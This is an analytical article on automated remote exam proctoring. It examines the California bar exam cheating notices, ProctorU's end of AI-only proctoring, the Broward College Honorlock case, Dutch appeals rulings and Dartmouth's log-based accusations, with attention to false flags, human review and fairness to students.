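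Recipients had ten days to send a statement. Two defence lawyers, Erin Joyce and Megan Zavieh, told ABA Journal that some of their clients' notices had no date or signature. "How do you have 10 days from nothing?" Joyce asked. In July, the State Bar had promised that applicants could request the flagged video to respond. According to EFF, applicants did not have the video in December and did not expect to get it before their replies were due. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) reported that access to the video came with the right to a hearing. Applicants could request a hearing only after the State Bar had imposed a sanction for a disputable offence, and those accused of an indisputable offence had no right to one.

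Applicants have difficulty answering a charge like this from memory. An applicant who closed her eyes to think during the third essay will not remember it two months later, and if she guesses at an explanation, the guess may not match the recording. Some applicants could reconstruct what had happened. Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay, and he spent nearly three hours on the phone with the State Bar and ExamSoft seeking help. His notice accused him of using an electronic device. EFF also reported that many owners of Lenovo laptops seemed to have received flags because the software could not use the built-in microphone, although the microphone had worked in the practice exam.

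At first, the State Bar planned to withhold the October scores of applicants who contested a finding until it had resolved their cases, and to bar them from the February exam in the meantime. Several law school deans protested. By the end of December, the State Bar had agreed to let these applicants register for February while their challenges were pending.

### Did anyone watch the footage first?

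Joyce told ABA Journal that the State Bar had issued the notices "without humans reviewing the flagged files to speed the process along", and that this had panicked many applicants unnecessarily. The State Bar said that staff had reviewed the flagged videos before the managers' review. Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020) likewise credited "professional proctors with the state bar" with cutting the list from 3,190 to 432.

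Joyce had good evidence about her own clients, but she did not see the staff do their review. One client, a Hispanic man, received a notice because the facial recognition software had marked him "not present" during exams that he completed, and the State Bar later cleared him. Anyone who played that recording should have seen him, unless the picture was very poor. ExamSoft called the case "highly irregular", since its clients review each file. The managers withdrew 89% of the notices they had decided by January 8, which also suggests that the staff's review was quick. It doesn't prove that the staff skipped the review, because the managers had the applicants' replies and were applying a demanding standard.

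The software is unlikely to have removed 2,758 names from the list by itself, but the staff can't have watched much of the video. At most, they watched the flagged moments. The complete recordings of 3,190 people would run to about 30,000 hours, enough to occupy 75 people full time for the ten weeks between the exam and the notices.

California's staff may also have sorted some cases by reading written comments, without watching the videos. Staff at a New Zealand university that used ExamSoft did this in the same year, according to *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem* (Gourley, 2020) in the student magazine Critic. They read the vendor's comments on 6,670 flagged exams and then watched 351 videos. If California's staff worked similarly, some applicants could have received notices after a genuine staff review in which nobody played the video. This would fit most of what both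 sides said, although the State Bar specifically described a review of videos.

The promise of four layers does not settle the dispute, because it applied to final determinations and the State Bar did not regard a notice as one. The State Bar could therefore send an accusation after three layers and leave the fourth for later. This distinction would have been little comfort to a recipient who had just learned that her career was at risk.

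### Why other states accused fewer people

Other states also used ExamSoft's software for remote bar exams that October, and most accused far fewer applicants. The figures below come from the two ABA Journal articles.

| State | Remote test takers | Notices or investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 notices | 4.8% |
| Texas | 1,116 | Fewer than 20 notices | Under 1.8% |
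| Tennessee | 677 | 6 scores withheld | 0.9% |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 investigations | 0.3% |
| Florida | 2,186 | A "relatively small number" | Not disclosed |

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. A California notice invited the applicant to respond, whereas an investigation in New York may have been a later and more serious step. The outcomes are easier to compare. New York had closed nine of its 13 cases without further action, so it could uphold at most four, or 0.08% of its test takers. California had already affirmed 47 notices, or 0.53% of its test takers, nearly seven times New York's maximum. Cheating is unlikely to have been seven times as common in California.

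Greg Sarab, whose company Extegrity also makes bar exam software, thought the states' rules probably explained much of the difference. Each state sets its own standards of conduct, and some may have ignored a glance off-screen that others treated as a violation. California's rules were strict, which gave honest applicants more ways to break one. The rules prohibited water, required the webcam to be centred on the applicant's face, and counted a pet as another individual in the room.

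The sensitivity of the flagging may also have differed. ExamSoft said it shared "the basic parameters" for flagging with its clients. The New Zealand university asked for broad parameters, and 81% of its 8,188 exams were flagged. That is more than twice California's rate, even though California counted applicants, who each sat up to eight sessions, rather than individual exams. The university confirmed misconduct in ten cases.

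How carefully staff checked the flags before contacting anyone could also matter. Florida's director said that her staff reviewed every video the vendor had flagged, which let the board concentrate on a small number of cases. California described its own initial review in similar terms, and Florida did not publish its numbers, so it is unclear whether Florida's procedure was better. New York and ExamSoft declined to disclose how many New Yorkers the software had flagged, so we can't tell whether New York started with fewer flags or dismissed more of them.

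### The State Bar's defence

Amy Nuñez, the State Bar's director of admissions, told Bloomberg Tax that more than 3,000 flags were "not alarming" given the volume of applicants. Volume can explain the number of flags, but not why such a large proportion of applicants were flagged. Her colleague Teresa Ruano gave a better explanation, which was that some applicants had brought food, drinks or digital clocks into their rooms. A proctor at a test centre would have stopped them at the door, but the software let them carry on and recorded a violation. Coghlan and colleagues' point about exam halls applies here, since a warning before the exam would have spared both the applicant and the State Bar a case.

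Nuñez also argued that this was California's first high-stakes online exam, and that the alternative was to halt the exam and keep people out of the profession during a pandemic. That is a reasonable defence of holding the exam remotely, but it does not explain why the managers could not have finished their review before the notices went out. Doing so would have reduced the number of people accused from 432 to around 50. If the State Bar needed the applicants' explanations to decide the cases fairly, it could have sent the video with each notice and asked them to explain it.

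For the February 2021 exam, the State Bar planned to offer practice exams that looked more like the real one and to reword its notices to make clear that receiving a notice was different from having it affirmed. None of the changes Nuñez described would affect the flagging or give applicants the video sooner. The examiners' committee scheduled a discussion of the review process for late January, partly in closed session, according to the State Bar of California's *Committee of Bar Examiners Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2021).

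The State Bar also stayed with ExamSoft, under a new five-year contract worth $4 million. A state auditor later found that it had broken state policy by awarding the contract without evaluating whether it was the best value. Remote exams then stopped for a reason unrelated to the flags. In June 2021, the national body that supplies much of the test announced that it would provide its materials only for in-person exams unless public health authorities prohibited in-person testing. The State Bar of California (2021) therefore planned to hold the February 2022 exam in person. The State Bar tried remote testing again in February 2025, with live proctors.

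## ProctorU stops selling AI-only proctoring, 2021

On May 24, 2021, seven months after California's online bar exam, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring. One of its own proctors would instead watch each exam live or check the recording afterwards. ProctorU had about 1,500 clients. Its founder, Jarrod Morgan, told Inside Higher Ed that a significant number of colleges had chosen the cheaper automated option, though he had no exact number to release.

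ProctorU stopped new sales immediately and aimed to have existing customers on a service with human review by the 2021/22 academic year.

The company gave three reasons. Customers were not consistently reviewing the sessions that the software flagged. The flags could implicate innocent students, such as one who kept rubbing her eyes or one whose dog barked. And reviewing the recordings added work for instructors who already had too much to do.

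These three reasons are unlikely to all apply to the same instructor. An instructor who never opens a report loses no time over it and rarely harms a student. For all three problems to be serious, some instructors must have spent a long time on the recordings while others ignored them or punished students without looking. That may well have happened across 1,500 clients. Scott McFarland, ProctorU's chief executive, wrote in Times Higher Education that institutions either skipped the checks or did them incorrectly, but the company published a rate only for skipped checks.

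### What the 11% counts

ProctorU's main evidence was that customers reviewed about 11% of flagged sessions. Several versions of this figure have since appeared, including different ones in McFarland's article and The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022).

| Where the figure appeared | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ProctorU's announcement | 11% of flagged sessions, reviewed by the school or testing authority |
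| Times Higher Education | 11% of all recorded sessions |
| Inside Higher Ed | About 10% of faculty members, who review the video |
| The New York Times | 11% of the time, someone opened the video of flagged behaviour |

Whether the 11% refers to flagged sessions or all recorded sessions makes a large difference. According to a ProctorU sales sheet, one exam in three needs review because of suspicious behaviour. If that was also true of the AI-only service, customers who reviewed 11% of flagged sessions would have reviewed less than 4% of all recorded sessions. If they instead reviewed 11% of all recorded sessions and opened only flagged ones, they would have reviewed a third of the flagged sessions.

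The announcement's version is probably right. eCampus News gave the same version, and The New York Times gave a similar one. McFarland may have been imprecise. Inside Higher Ed's version resembles its mistake about the Iowa audit, when it also reported a share of flags as a share of people.

As with the Iowa figures, it is unclear what counted as a review. If ProctorU measured how often somebody opened a video, then 11% is an upper limit on how often customers watched flagged video carefully. But it may understate how often they considered a flag, because an instructor might read "background noise" in the report and reasonably decide not to watch the video. ProctorU did not publish the number of sessions, the period they covered or the results for different kinds of customer. A few large universities that used the cameras only as a deterrent could have lowered the average.

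ProctorU had an interest in reporting a low figure because it was about to sell the remedy. But the figure also reflected badly on the company. It had offered the automated package on the condition that instructors would review the reports, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021), and was now admitting that most had not.

### Nine hours for one exam

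The company estimated that an instructor would need nine hours to review a one-hour exam taken by 150 students, or 3.6 minutes per student. Watching every recording in full would take 150 hours, so the company must have assumed that the instructor would skip most of the footage.

If only a third of the sessions had flags, the instructor would have 50 recordings to check and almost 11 minutes for each. That is enough time to play several flagged moments and the minutes around them. An instructor who spent 3.6 minutes on each flagged session and ignored the others would finish in three hours. ProctorU did not explain which method it meant. Nine hours seems reasonable to review the flags carefully, but it is far too little to find cheating the software missed.

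Even three hours is a lot to ask of someone who also has 150 exams to mark, and a course may have several exams. McFarland added that academics lack the training to tell normal behaviour from cheating on video, and admitted that people in general are not always good at it.

### How ProctorU's own staff review a session

In the new arrangement, the software still flags possible problems. Higher Ed Dive reported that a trained proctor and one other person then have to verify the suspicious behaviour before the company sends a report to the instructor, who makes the final decision. Morgan said, for example, that a human proctor can tell whether a student who turns around during the exam is asking someone for an answer or talking to a four-year-old who wants a drink of water.

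*Online Proctoring* (2022), a process document from ProctorU's parent company, Meazure Learning, describes the review process. After the exam, a proctor reviews the screen and webcam recordings and notes any other person in the room, forbidden materials, talking, unpermitted breaks and, if the exam allows no notes, looking away from the screen. A separate team writes an incident report if the events warrant one.

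As with California's layers of review, the second check helps most if it is independent of the first. Here the proctor knows what the software flagged, and the second reviewer presumably knows that the proctor found it suspicious. If both see a red mark beside a student's downward glance, the second opinion may add little.

Accounts also differ on how much the proctors review. McFarland promised that a proctor would review or watch "every single test session". The New York Times reported that proctors review all suspicious behaviour, which could mean only the flagged moments. In that case they would filter out false flags but not find cheating in sessions the software passed.

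The company had about 1,300 proctors in 2022, according to The New York Times. They were contractors, and most worked abroad in countries with cheaper labour. ProctorU had administered four million exams the year before. If every proctor worked 2,000 hours a year, a full-time schedule, the company would have had about 39 minutes of staff time per exam, including time for live proctoring and checking identity cards. That was enough to spend several minutes on every recording, but not to watch each exam individually from beginning to end.

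The College Post's *ProctorU Ditches AI Proctoring* reported that the company planned more than six weeks of training for all proctors. Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Inside Higher Ed that she wanted to know more about this training. EFF complained that ProctorU, in its reply to the US Senate, said its proctors could distinguish behaviour caused by a disability from an attempt to cheat but did not explain how they learned to do so.

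### The 85% reduction

McFarland claimed that faculty have 85% fewer flagged incidents to review when a proctor is involved. On ProctorU's estimate, this would cut the instructor's nine hours to about 80 minutes.

The sales sheet gives slightly different numbers for Review+, the service in which staff check recordings after the exam. One exam in three has suspicious behaviour, but after the staff's review customers need to examine only 7–9% of all exams, a reduction of 73–79%. With a live proctor who can step in, the share is 1% or less, according to the sheet. Going from 7% to 1% is a reduction of 86%, so McFarland may have been describing the advantage of live proctoring over staff review, or he may have averaged the two services.

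Either way, the percentage measures how much work the proctors save the instructor, not how well they judge. The hypothetical university's software flagged 220 sessions, 30 of which involved cheating, so an 85% reduction would leave 33. Excellent proctors would send the instructor all 30 sessions with cheating and three without. Proctors who discarded sessions at random would save the instructor as much time, but would send about five sessions with cheating and 28 without.

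### What the proctors found

Meazure Learning (2022) published results for three million of the exams that ProctorU administered in 2021. Proctors recorded a "confirmed breach" in 6.6% of them, or about 200,000. The rate was 7.2% in higher education and 3.8% in professional testing. It had been 3.9% overall in 2020 and just under 0.5% in the 15 months before the pandemic.

The New York Times rounded the result to 7% and described it as academic misconduct. The company counts a breach only if it may have given the test taker an unfair advantage, so a barking dog should not qualify. But trained proctors only need to believe there is evidence of a breach. Schools make the actual findings, and they may have rejected many of these cases.

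Ashley Norris, the company's chief compliance officer, called the breaches "provable cheating" and the rate "obscenely high". Cheating probably increased when millions of students began taking exams at home. The change of policy could also explain part of the rise, if proctors began in May 2021 to examine recordings that nobody at the company would previously have watched. A change in the mix of customers could have contributed too. The published totals don't separate these causes.

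ProctorU's figures also support catching problems before an exam begins. In 2021, 68.7% of sessions started with forbidden materials in the room, up from 60.3% before the pandemic. Most of these test-takers were presumably not planning to cheat, and a proctor who checks the room at the start can have them put the materials away.

The University of Sydney received over 30,000 reports from ProctorU in 2021, according to its student newspaper, Honi Soit. It referred 829 cases to faculties or the registrar, and 364 ended in a finding of academic dishonesty. *What you need to know about end of semester exams* (2020), a university guide that was later updated, gives the number of potential breaches reported to faculties as 859.

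At most 1.2% of the reports therefore led to a finding, although 44% of the referrals did. Honi Soit's conclusion that ProctorU's detection was unreliable does not follow from these figures, because the newspaper did not say what counts as a report. If the 30,000 reports included dropped connections and children walking into the room, most of them were not accusations of cheating. The newspaper also called the reports automated, but the university told students that a proctored exam is "100% supervised".

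The Sydney figures show that a university can pay for human proctors and still have a lot to review. In 2022, the number of reports rose to 66,000, and the university told Honi Soit that it was adding staff to process cases. Its integrity office told the academic board that it was "very easy" for students to avoid detection, though the office saw some evidence that proctoring deterred cheating.

### A principled decision or a profitable one

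Shea Swauger, a librarian and researcher at the University of Colorado Denver, told Inside Higher Ed that the announcement was "ethics-washing". Jodi Feeney, the chief operating officer of ProctorU's competitor Respondus, found it funny that the company had chosen to "lob grenades over their shoulders as they exited the room". She doubted that ProctorU had ever wanted a cheap automated product to take sales from its lucrative human proctoring. She said a typical university paid Respondus less than 25 cents a session, while live proctoring often cost $25.

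ProctorU stood to earn more per exam from the change. McNeese State University's *ProtcorU Pricing*, an older price list, gives $15 for an hour of live proctoring, $8 for an automated session with staff review and what appears to be $5 for the cheapest automated service. Moving from the cheapest service to staff review would cost an extra $450 for a class of 150. If the instructor would otherwise have spent nine hours on the recordings, the university would be paying $50 for each hour saved. The difference was $1 at MSU Denver, which paid $11 for the automated service, according to its *ProctorU Record+ (formerly Auto)*, and $12 with a review by ProctorU's staff, according to its *ProctorU Review+*.

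The new policy looks like a good deal for instructors who had been reviewing recordings conscientiously, but ProctorU's evidence suggests there were few of them. For a university whose instructors never opened the recordings, the policy raised the price and saved no time, but it provided the review that the university was already supposed to be doing.

The decision could also lose ProctorU customers who wanted cheap deterrence to Respondus or Proctorio. McNeese already recommended Respondus to its faculty to keep costs down for students. But ProctorU already sold a staff-reviewed service, so it did not need to develop a replacement. It was dropping its lowest tier at a time when automated proctoring was attracting petitions and a Senate inquiry. Morgan said that the company had been discussing human oversight for a long time, and that the surge in use during the pandemic made it undeniable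 that customers were not using the service as intended.

ProctorU's decision could be sound even if it was also profitable. Its strongest argument is that many customers weren't doing the checking the product depended on. That argument is consistent with the Iowa audit and doesn't depend on the company's motives. ProctorU's claims about how well its own proctors do the job deserve more suspicion, because the company alone chose what to measure.

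### Who answers for a false flag

EFF welcomed the end of AI-only proctoring but accused the whole industry of an "AI shell game". It argued that vendors advertised software that could detect cheating, then disclaimed responsibility for the results by pointing out that educators made the final decision. ProctorU had told senators that it "primarily uses human proctoring" while also selling Record+, an entry-level service that used no human proctors. Swauger argued that if the software flags disabled students or students of colour more often, the vendor can say that it never accused them of anything.

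The two claims are compatible, since a company can advertise that its software detects cheating and still warn that it will sometimes flag innocent behaviour. But the warning is a poor defence once the company knows that customers are acting on flags without checking them. ProctorU did not say when it first learned that most flagged sessions went unreviewed, so it is unclear how long it kept selling the service with that knowledge.

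In its announcement, ProctorU maintained that it had never used AI to determine misconduct. But Morgan conceded much of the criticism when he told Inside Higher Ed that it was "unfair to expect faculty to do that work". ProctorU took over checking the AI flags, but McFarland wrote that the institution still determines guilt, "as it always has".

McFarland expected faculty to pay more attention to flags that a proctor had confirmed, and so make better decisions. EFF worried that teachers would trust the vendor and overlook even more false flags. Both predicted that instructors would defer to ProctorU's staff, but they disagreed about whether that would be good for students. An instructor who gets ten reports instead of fifty has more time to question each one, but also better reason to believe it.

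Swauger saw a harm that could occur even if every instructor reviewed the flags correctly. An instructor who constantly receives alerts about disabled students may start to treat them with suspicion, even if none of the alerts leads to a finding. Vendor review should reduce this harm if the proctors discard most false flags before the instructor sees them, but it will not help if they tend to make the same mistakes as the software. Morgan said that human review would be particularly important for students with special accommodations.

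Other critics objected to remote proctoring whether or not a person checked the flags. Albert Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, was glad that ProctorU was pulling back but told Higher Ed Dive that he didn't see how the company could "defend this model at all". He preferred projects and other kinds of assessment to high-stakes tests. Young (2021) reported in *Amid Objections to Automated Proctoring, One Company Abandons the Practice* that the University of Michigan-Dearborn had changed its official guidance from discouraging remote proctoring to prohibiting it. Mitchel Sollenberger, an associate provost there, was most concerned about privacy. He also noted that many students had unreliable internet or lived in crowded homes where they could not find a quiet room.

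These critics think adding human reviewers can make matters worse, because a stranger then watches the student in her bedroom. A Proctorio spokesperson used the same argument to defend automation, telling Young that live proctors were more invasive than software and brought inconsistent quality and "uncomfortable situations for test takers". The point about privacy is fair, but somebody still has to watch the flagged video in Proctorio's automated service, and the student may find it more uncomfortable if that person is her own instructor.

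### The testing industry's standard

ProctorU supported its decision by citing best practices published in 2015 by two trade bodies, the Association of Test Publishers and the National College Testing Association. The document did not count "record and review" as proctoring and advised against it for exams that needed high security. It accepted that recording could be better than no supervision "provided the videos are all actually reviewed", and provided that the reviewers had detailed guidance on spotting suspicious behaviour.

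Customers who reviewed 11% of flagged sessions fell far short of this condition. An instructor who checked every flag but skipped the unflagged recordings also failed to meet it, because it covers all the videos. ProctorU's Review+ is also a record-and-review service, so it can meet the condition if staff review every session, but it still isn't proctoring by the 2015 definition.

The two associations wrote a fuller standard and published it in the fall of 2024, according to the National College Testing Association's *NCTA-ATP Online Observation of Tests Standards*. A draft from that year, the Association of Test Publishers' *Assessment Industry Standards and Best Practices for the Online Observation of Tests*, treats exams "without a proctor" as an ordinary category with its own rules. Nobody watches these exams in real time, but a person can review the recording "as needed".

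The draft has stricter rules for what happens after a flag. If AI recommends a negative outcome, a person must review it. The school or testing body may delegate that review to the vendor but must keep the final decision. People who review recordings ("auditors" in the draft) must have training and disclose conflicts of interest, whether they work for the vendor or the school. Few of the instructors in ProctorU's 11% are likely to have had such training.

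The draft moved the emphasis from reviewing every video to reviewing every adverse decision. This protects students from automatic punishment, but it could also be easier than under the 2015 text for an exam to comply without anyone watching a recording. The standard still requires schools to review the vendor's reports to see which incidents need action, but it is voluntary. The chief executive of ProctorFree, a proctoring vendor, co-chaired the committee that wrote it, which also included staff of the vendors Proctorio, Honorlock, Examity and Meazure Learning.

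### Competitors, and what ProctorU sells now

ProctorU hoped to change the industry, but its main rivals did not follow. Six months later, *Automated Proctoring Swept In During Pandemic. It's Likely to Stick Around* (Young, 2021) described sales of proctoring software as robust and ProctorU's decision as one company's retreat. In 2026, Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* still says that Proctorio uses software rather than a live proctor and that instructors are responsible for reviewing any flags. Honorlock has moved partway toward ProctorU's approach by combining AI monitoring with human proctors who look into potential misconduct.

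Meazure Learning's product descriptions still follow the 2021 policy. According to its *Review+*, staff review every recording, and the company creates an incident report only if a certified proctor confirms that the behaviour broke the exam's rules. Record+, the old AI-only product, is still the cheapest service, but Meazure Learning's *ProctorU Proctoring Platform* now describes it as an automated launch with recording and "professional review".

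Customers describe Record+ inconsistently. Boise State University tells students in *ProctorU Record+* that proctors review the footage. But *ProctorU Service Line Comparison*, a help page for users in Louisiana that was last modified in March 2026, calls Record+ "Fully Automated with AI" and contrasts it with the "human-proctored" Live+. That label may mean only that no one watches during the exam, but instructors who rely on it would not know that a proctor is supposed to check the recording, and might give a report less weight than ProctorU intends.

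Judging by the prices, the check is probably brief. LSU Online's *Proctoring Fees* lists Review+ at $5 an exam, including a live launch, compared with $15 for Live+. For $5, a proctor has to greet the student, inspect her ID and room, and later review the recording. Probably no one watches an hour-long exam from start to finish at normal speed, and the time spent on each student may be closer to the 3.6 minutes that ProctorU once considered too much to ask of an instructor.

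## An instructor watches the video and decides: Broward College, 2022

In February 2022, an instructor at Broward College, a community college in Florida, reviewed the video of a flagged exam, something most of ProctorU's customers had not done. She then gave the student a zero. The 17-year-old student denied cheating.

Kashmir Hill reported the case that May in The New York Times. The student was finishing a programme that leads to a high school diploma and an associate degree at the same time. Her biology class was entirely online, and she had never met the instructor or the nearly 40 other students. For the second exam, which used the proctoring software Honorlock, she set up her laptop in her living room, posed for a photo, showed her student ID and turned the camera around the room.

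A few days later, the instructor emailed her to say that Honorlock had flagged her and that the video showed her "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions". The instructor referred the matter to the dean of student affairs and said that the zero would remain if the college found her responsible for academic dishonesty. In a video meeting with the two of them, the student explained that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions". She kept the zero and got a warning on her record.

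### Fifty seconds from an hour

Accused students rarely receive the evidence against them, according to Hill, but this one got a 50-second clip, about 1.4% of the hour. The student begins the exam at 8:29 a.m. and scrolls through four questions without answering any. She seems to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. Part of Honorlock's log is also visible. It shows at least one red flag, indicating highly suspicious behaviour, a minute into the exam.

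The software correctly detected that she looked down, but the clip does not show whether she was looking at notes, a phone or the table. More accurate software would not help, since a perfect gaze detector would produce the same flag. The flag was a true positive by Respondus's narrow definition, but nobody outside the case can say whether she broke a rule.

The clip also doesn't show everything the instructor alleged. Looking down and then immediately entering a correct answer is more suspicious than only looking down. The instructor may have seen this sequence elsewhere in the recording, but the student did not receive that footage. Even that sequence would be weak evidence, because people may also look down while thinking about an answer.

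Hill doesn't report which direction the college found the student had disobeyed, so it is hard to tell what it decided she had done. The exam rules prohibited looking offscreen to read notes. If the finding was based on that rule, the college needed evidence of notes, and the clip contains none. If another direction required her to keep her eyes on the screen, the clip could prove a violation, but not cheating. The college's spokeswoman would not discuss the case, but said that a first warning "for dishonesty" would not stop a student from graduating or transferring credits. Either way, the student received the zero that the instructor had threatened for dishonesty.

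### How a flag can shape the review

The instructor opened the video, but her review could still have depended on the flag. A red mark directs the reviewer to a particular minute, and the evidence against the Broward student came from the first minute or so of the exam. Someone who watched the whole hour might have found that the student also looked down after answering or while the screen was loading, which would make the early glances less suspicious. Hill doesn't say how much the instructor watched.

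A flag also shows the reviewer what to look for. Instead of having to find something that suggests cheating, she may ask whether the student can explain the flagged behaviour. The student at Broward had no way to prove her explanation, and the college didn't accept it. Honorlock sometimes has live proctors ask students about a high number of flags during the exam, but Hill mentions no such conversation in this case.

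The reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that at the hypothetical university, where 30 of the 220 flagged students had cheated, every flag was for looking down. A reviewer who played all 220 clips would see a student looking down in each one. That would seem to confirm the flag, but the chance that any given student had cheated would still be 14%. To learn more, the reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a phone in the picture or an answer copied from a website.

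Comparing the clip with other students' recordings might have helped the instructor at Broward. Several of those recordings appear briefly in the screen capture that contains the clip. If most of the class also looked down between questions, this student's glances meant very little. Hill does not report whether the instructor made the comparison.

Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, told Hill that schools treat the software's output "as the word of God". At Broward, the instructor reviewed the video and the dean heard the student's side, so the college didn't quite do that, but neither step seems to have added evidence of cheating. Quintin suggested that schools have outside experts review the evidence. An expert could explain what triggered the flag and warn the college not to read too much into it, but could not determine what was on the table.

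A rule requiring human review would not have changed the result either, because Broward's instructor could have satisfied it by watching the clip. A draft of Ontario Tech University's *Online Examination Proctoring Directive* has such a rule. It says that suspicious events alone do not determine misconduct and that a proctor must review them. To change the result, the rule would also have to specify what the reviewer must find.

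### Race and the machine's label

The student described herself to The New York Times as a Black woman wrongfully accused by an algorithm. Honorlock detects faces with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis tool. Joy Buolamwini, a computer researcher who directs the Algorithmic Justice League, had found that gender classification software, including Rekognition, performed worst on darker-skinned women. Detecting a face is a different task, but she thought that a company with one biased face product probably had others.

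The New York Times ran images from the exam video through Rekognition, which detected a face with 99.9% confidence and wrongly classified the student as a man with 59% confidence. The gender error doesn't matter for the flag, because Honorlock flags test takers whose faces disappear. A detector might still lose a dark-skinned face sooner than a light-skinned one when the student tilts her head, and the newspaper's check doesn't rule this out.

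Buolamwini's main argument would apply even if the software worked perfectly. She wrote that students of colour already face stigma and presumption, which can get worse "when a machine label feeds into confirmation bias". If two students look down for the same ten seconds and get the same flag, a reviewer who already expects one of them to cheat could take the flag as proof against her and excuse the other. There is no evidence that Broward's instructor did this, and a single case could hardly provide any. Researchers could test for this bias by showing instructors similar flagged clips of students of different races.

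Honorlock's spokeswoman, Tess Mitchell, said that the company never definitively identifies cheaters and that advising schools on flagged behaviour was not its role. "It can be challenging to interpret a student's actions," she said. "That's why we don't." But a red flag for highly suspicious behaviour is an interpretation. Broward's spokeswoman said that faculty "exercise their best judgment" about Honorlock's reports. Neither reply explains how an instructor should distinguish thinking from reading notes. The instructor did not respond to Hill.

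The student may have cheated. Hill does not claim otherwise, and neither the student's answers nor the rest of the video is public. *Incident 301* in the AI Incident Database lists Hill's article as its only report. Its automated classification names AI as the main cause and leaves out the instructor and the dean. The student graduated in May and told Hill that she now tries to be "like a mannequin" during tests.

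### The same glance before an appeals board

A Dutch student accused of much the same behaviour won her appeal. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Uitspraak 2021/19/986* (2021) concerns a neuropsychology exam in November 2020. An invigilator reported that the student kept looking down and to the right as if reading, and listed five timestamps over 46 minutes. Members of the exam board watched the recording several times and became convinced she had cheated. They annulled the exam, which she had failed with a 3.4 out of 10, and the resit, which she had passed.

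The exam board also argued that the student had not responded to its invitations to discuss the video and that, when it eventually asked what she had been looking at, she said it was probably her mouse. It added that the invigilator had seen "reading behaviour" in eight other students, all of whom admitted using a crib sheet.

The appeals board overturned the decision. The rules required the exam board to be convinced of misconduct, and the appeals board held that suspicion based on the video was not enough without other evidence. The student's silence didn't count as evidence, because she was free to decline the invitation.

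The eight confessions are the best argument against this ruling. If everyone else who behaved the same way had cheated, the invigilator was evidently good at spotting crib sheets, and the chance that the student was guilty was much higher than one in seven. But the others may have behaved more blatantly, and their confessions don't show what was beside her screen. The appeals board did not discuss the confessions in its reasoning. It seems to have wanted evidence about this particular student, as a Broward student in her position might have.

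In a later case, there was other evidence before anyone watched the video. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Zaaknummer 22.577* (2023), an examiner and plagiarism software found that a law student's answers matched text from a website for sharing study notes and from a tax firm. The exam board then watched the recording and saw her repeatedly look aside before typing. She said she had been drafting on scrap paper. The board replied that the video showed no drafting and that she would have looked down to write.

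The student also said she had memorised the text, but the matches included punctuation, small mistakes and incorrect names. The appeals board thought it extremely unlikely that only her answers would match the sources so closely, and dismissed the appeal. The reviewers knew about the matches when they watched the video, so they may have read too much into her glances. This matters less here than at Broward, because the case against her was strong without the glances.

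She had also objected that she could not see the video before the exam board first questioned her. The appeals board sympathised but found no harm, because she conceded that seeing it would not have changed her explanation.

In Open Universiteit's *Zaak 2025-159* (2026), a student's glances counted for more because the recordings had sound. She had looked to the left before answering multiple-choice questions in two psychology exams. Just before starting one exam, she was recorded discussing with a man where he should hold his finger. Two days later, a man in the room asked when he should duck while she was scanning it with her camera. The appeals board concluded that he had been signalling answers with his fingers.

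The exam board had to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The student lost both appeals, and her penalties for the second exam included a six-month ban from all the university's exams.

Even in this case, the exam board misread a screenshot from the second exam, thinking it showed a person on the bed behind the student. According to Open Universiteit's *Zaak 2025-161* (2026), the appeals board examined the recording and found that the supposed person was a piece of clothing. The exam board had good reason to expect somebody in the room, which may explain the mistake. Correcting it didn't change the outcome, because the appeals board could also draw on the conversation.

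A university can also void an exam result without deciding whether the student cheated. In Open Universiteit's *Zaak 2023-166* (2023), a student left the camera's view during a four-hour exam to use the toilet. By his account, he was gone for a minute at most. The appeals board held that his absence alone justified voiding the result, since nobody could know what he had done off camera. The ban on toilet breaks is harsh, and students at the university's study centres could go with an invigilator. But the university did not accuse him of fraud, and he kept his exam attempt. Broward's finding of noncompliance also did not include the word "cheating", but the student received a zero and a warning.

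None of these Dutch decisions rests on a flag from proctoring software. The Open Universiteit told its appeals board that an invigilator, not the software, identifies irregularities by reviewing the recording. The cases therefore show how a panel can judge footage, but not whether it would discount a suspicion score. American litigation has not settled that question either. *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* reports that a federal judge ruled against Cleveland State University's use of Honorlock in a dispute about privacy rights, not a contested flag.

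### Accusations from computer logs

Universities have made similar mistakes with records that seem more objective than a video. In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of opening course materials during closed-book remote exams. The charges rested on logs from Canvas, the school's course website, though Hill's article mentions proctoring software in connection with Dartmouth. Administrators had searched a year of the Canvas logs for activity during exams.

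Dartmouth's medical school dropped seven cases after some students argued that administrators had mistaken automated activity for cheating, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students*. In April, a committee recommended expulsion for three students and lesser sanctions for seven, the Associated Press reported in *Dartmouth med school drops cheating charges against students*. FIRE's *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation* says FIRE and EFF warned the school in March that it didn't have enough evidence.

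The New York Times then tested the software and found that students' devices could generate Canvas activity when nobody was using them, according to Slashdot's *Dartmouth Abandons Controversial Online Cheating Investigation at Medical School* (2021). In June, the dean dismissed the remaining charges. KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students* quotes his email, in which he cited new information from the course website's provider. He apologised to the students and kept the proceedings off their transcripts.

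As at Broward, people at Dartmouth had examined the data and inferred what a student was doing from evidence that had an innocent explanation. But others could test the Dartmouth students' explanation by leaving a device alone and checking whether it produced log entries. No comparable test can establish why someone looked down two weeks ago. EFF concluded from the Dartmouth case that schools using technical evidence, including evidence from proctoring apps, need technical expertise, due process and a route of appeal. Expertise resolved most of the uncertainty at Dartmouth, but the standard of proof mattered more at Broward.

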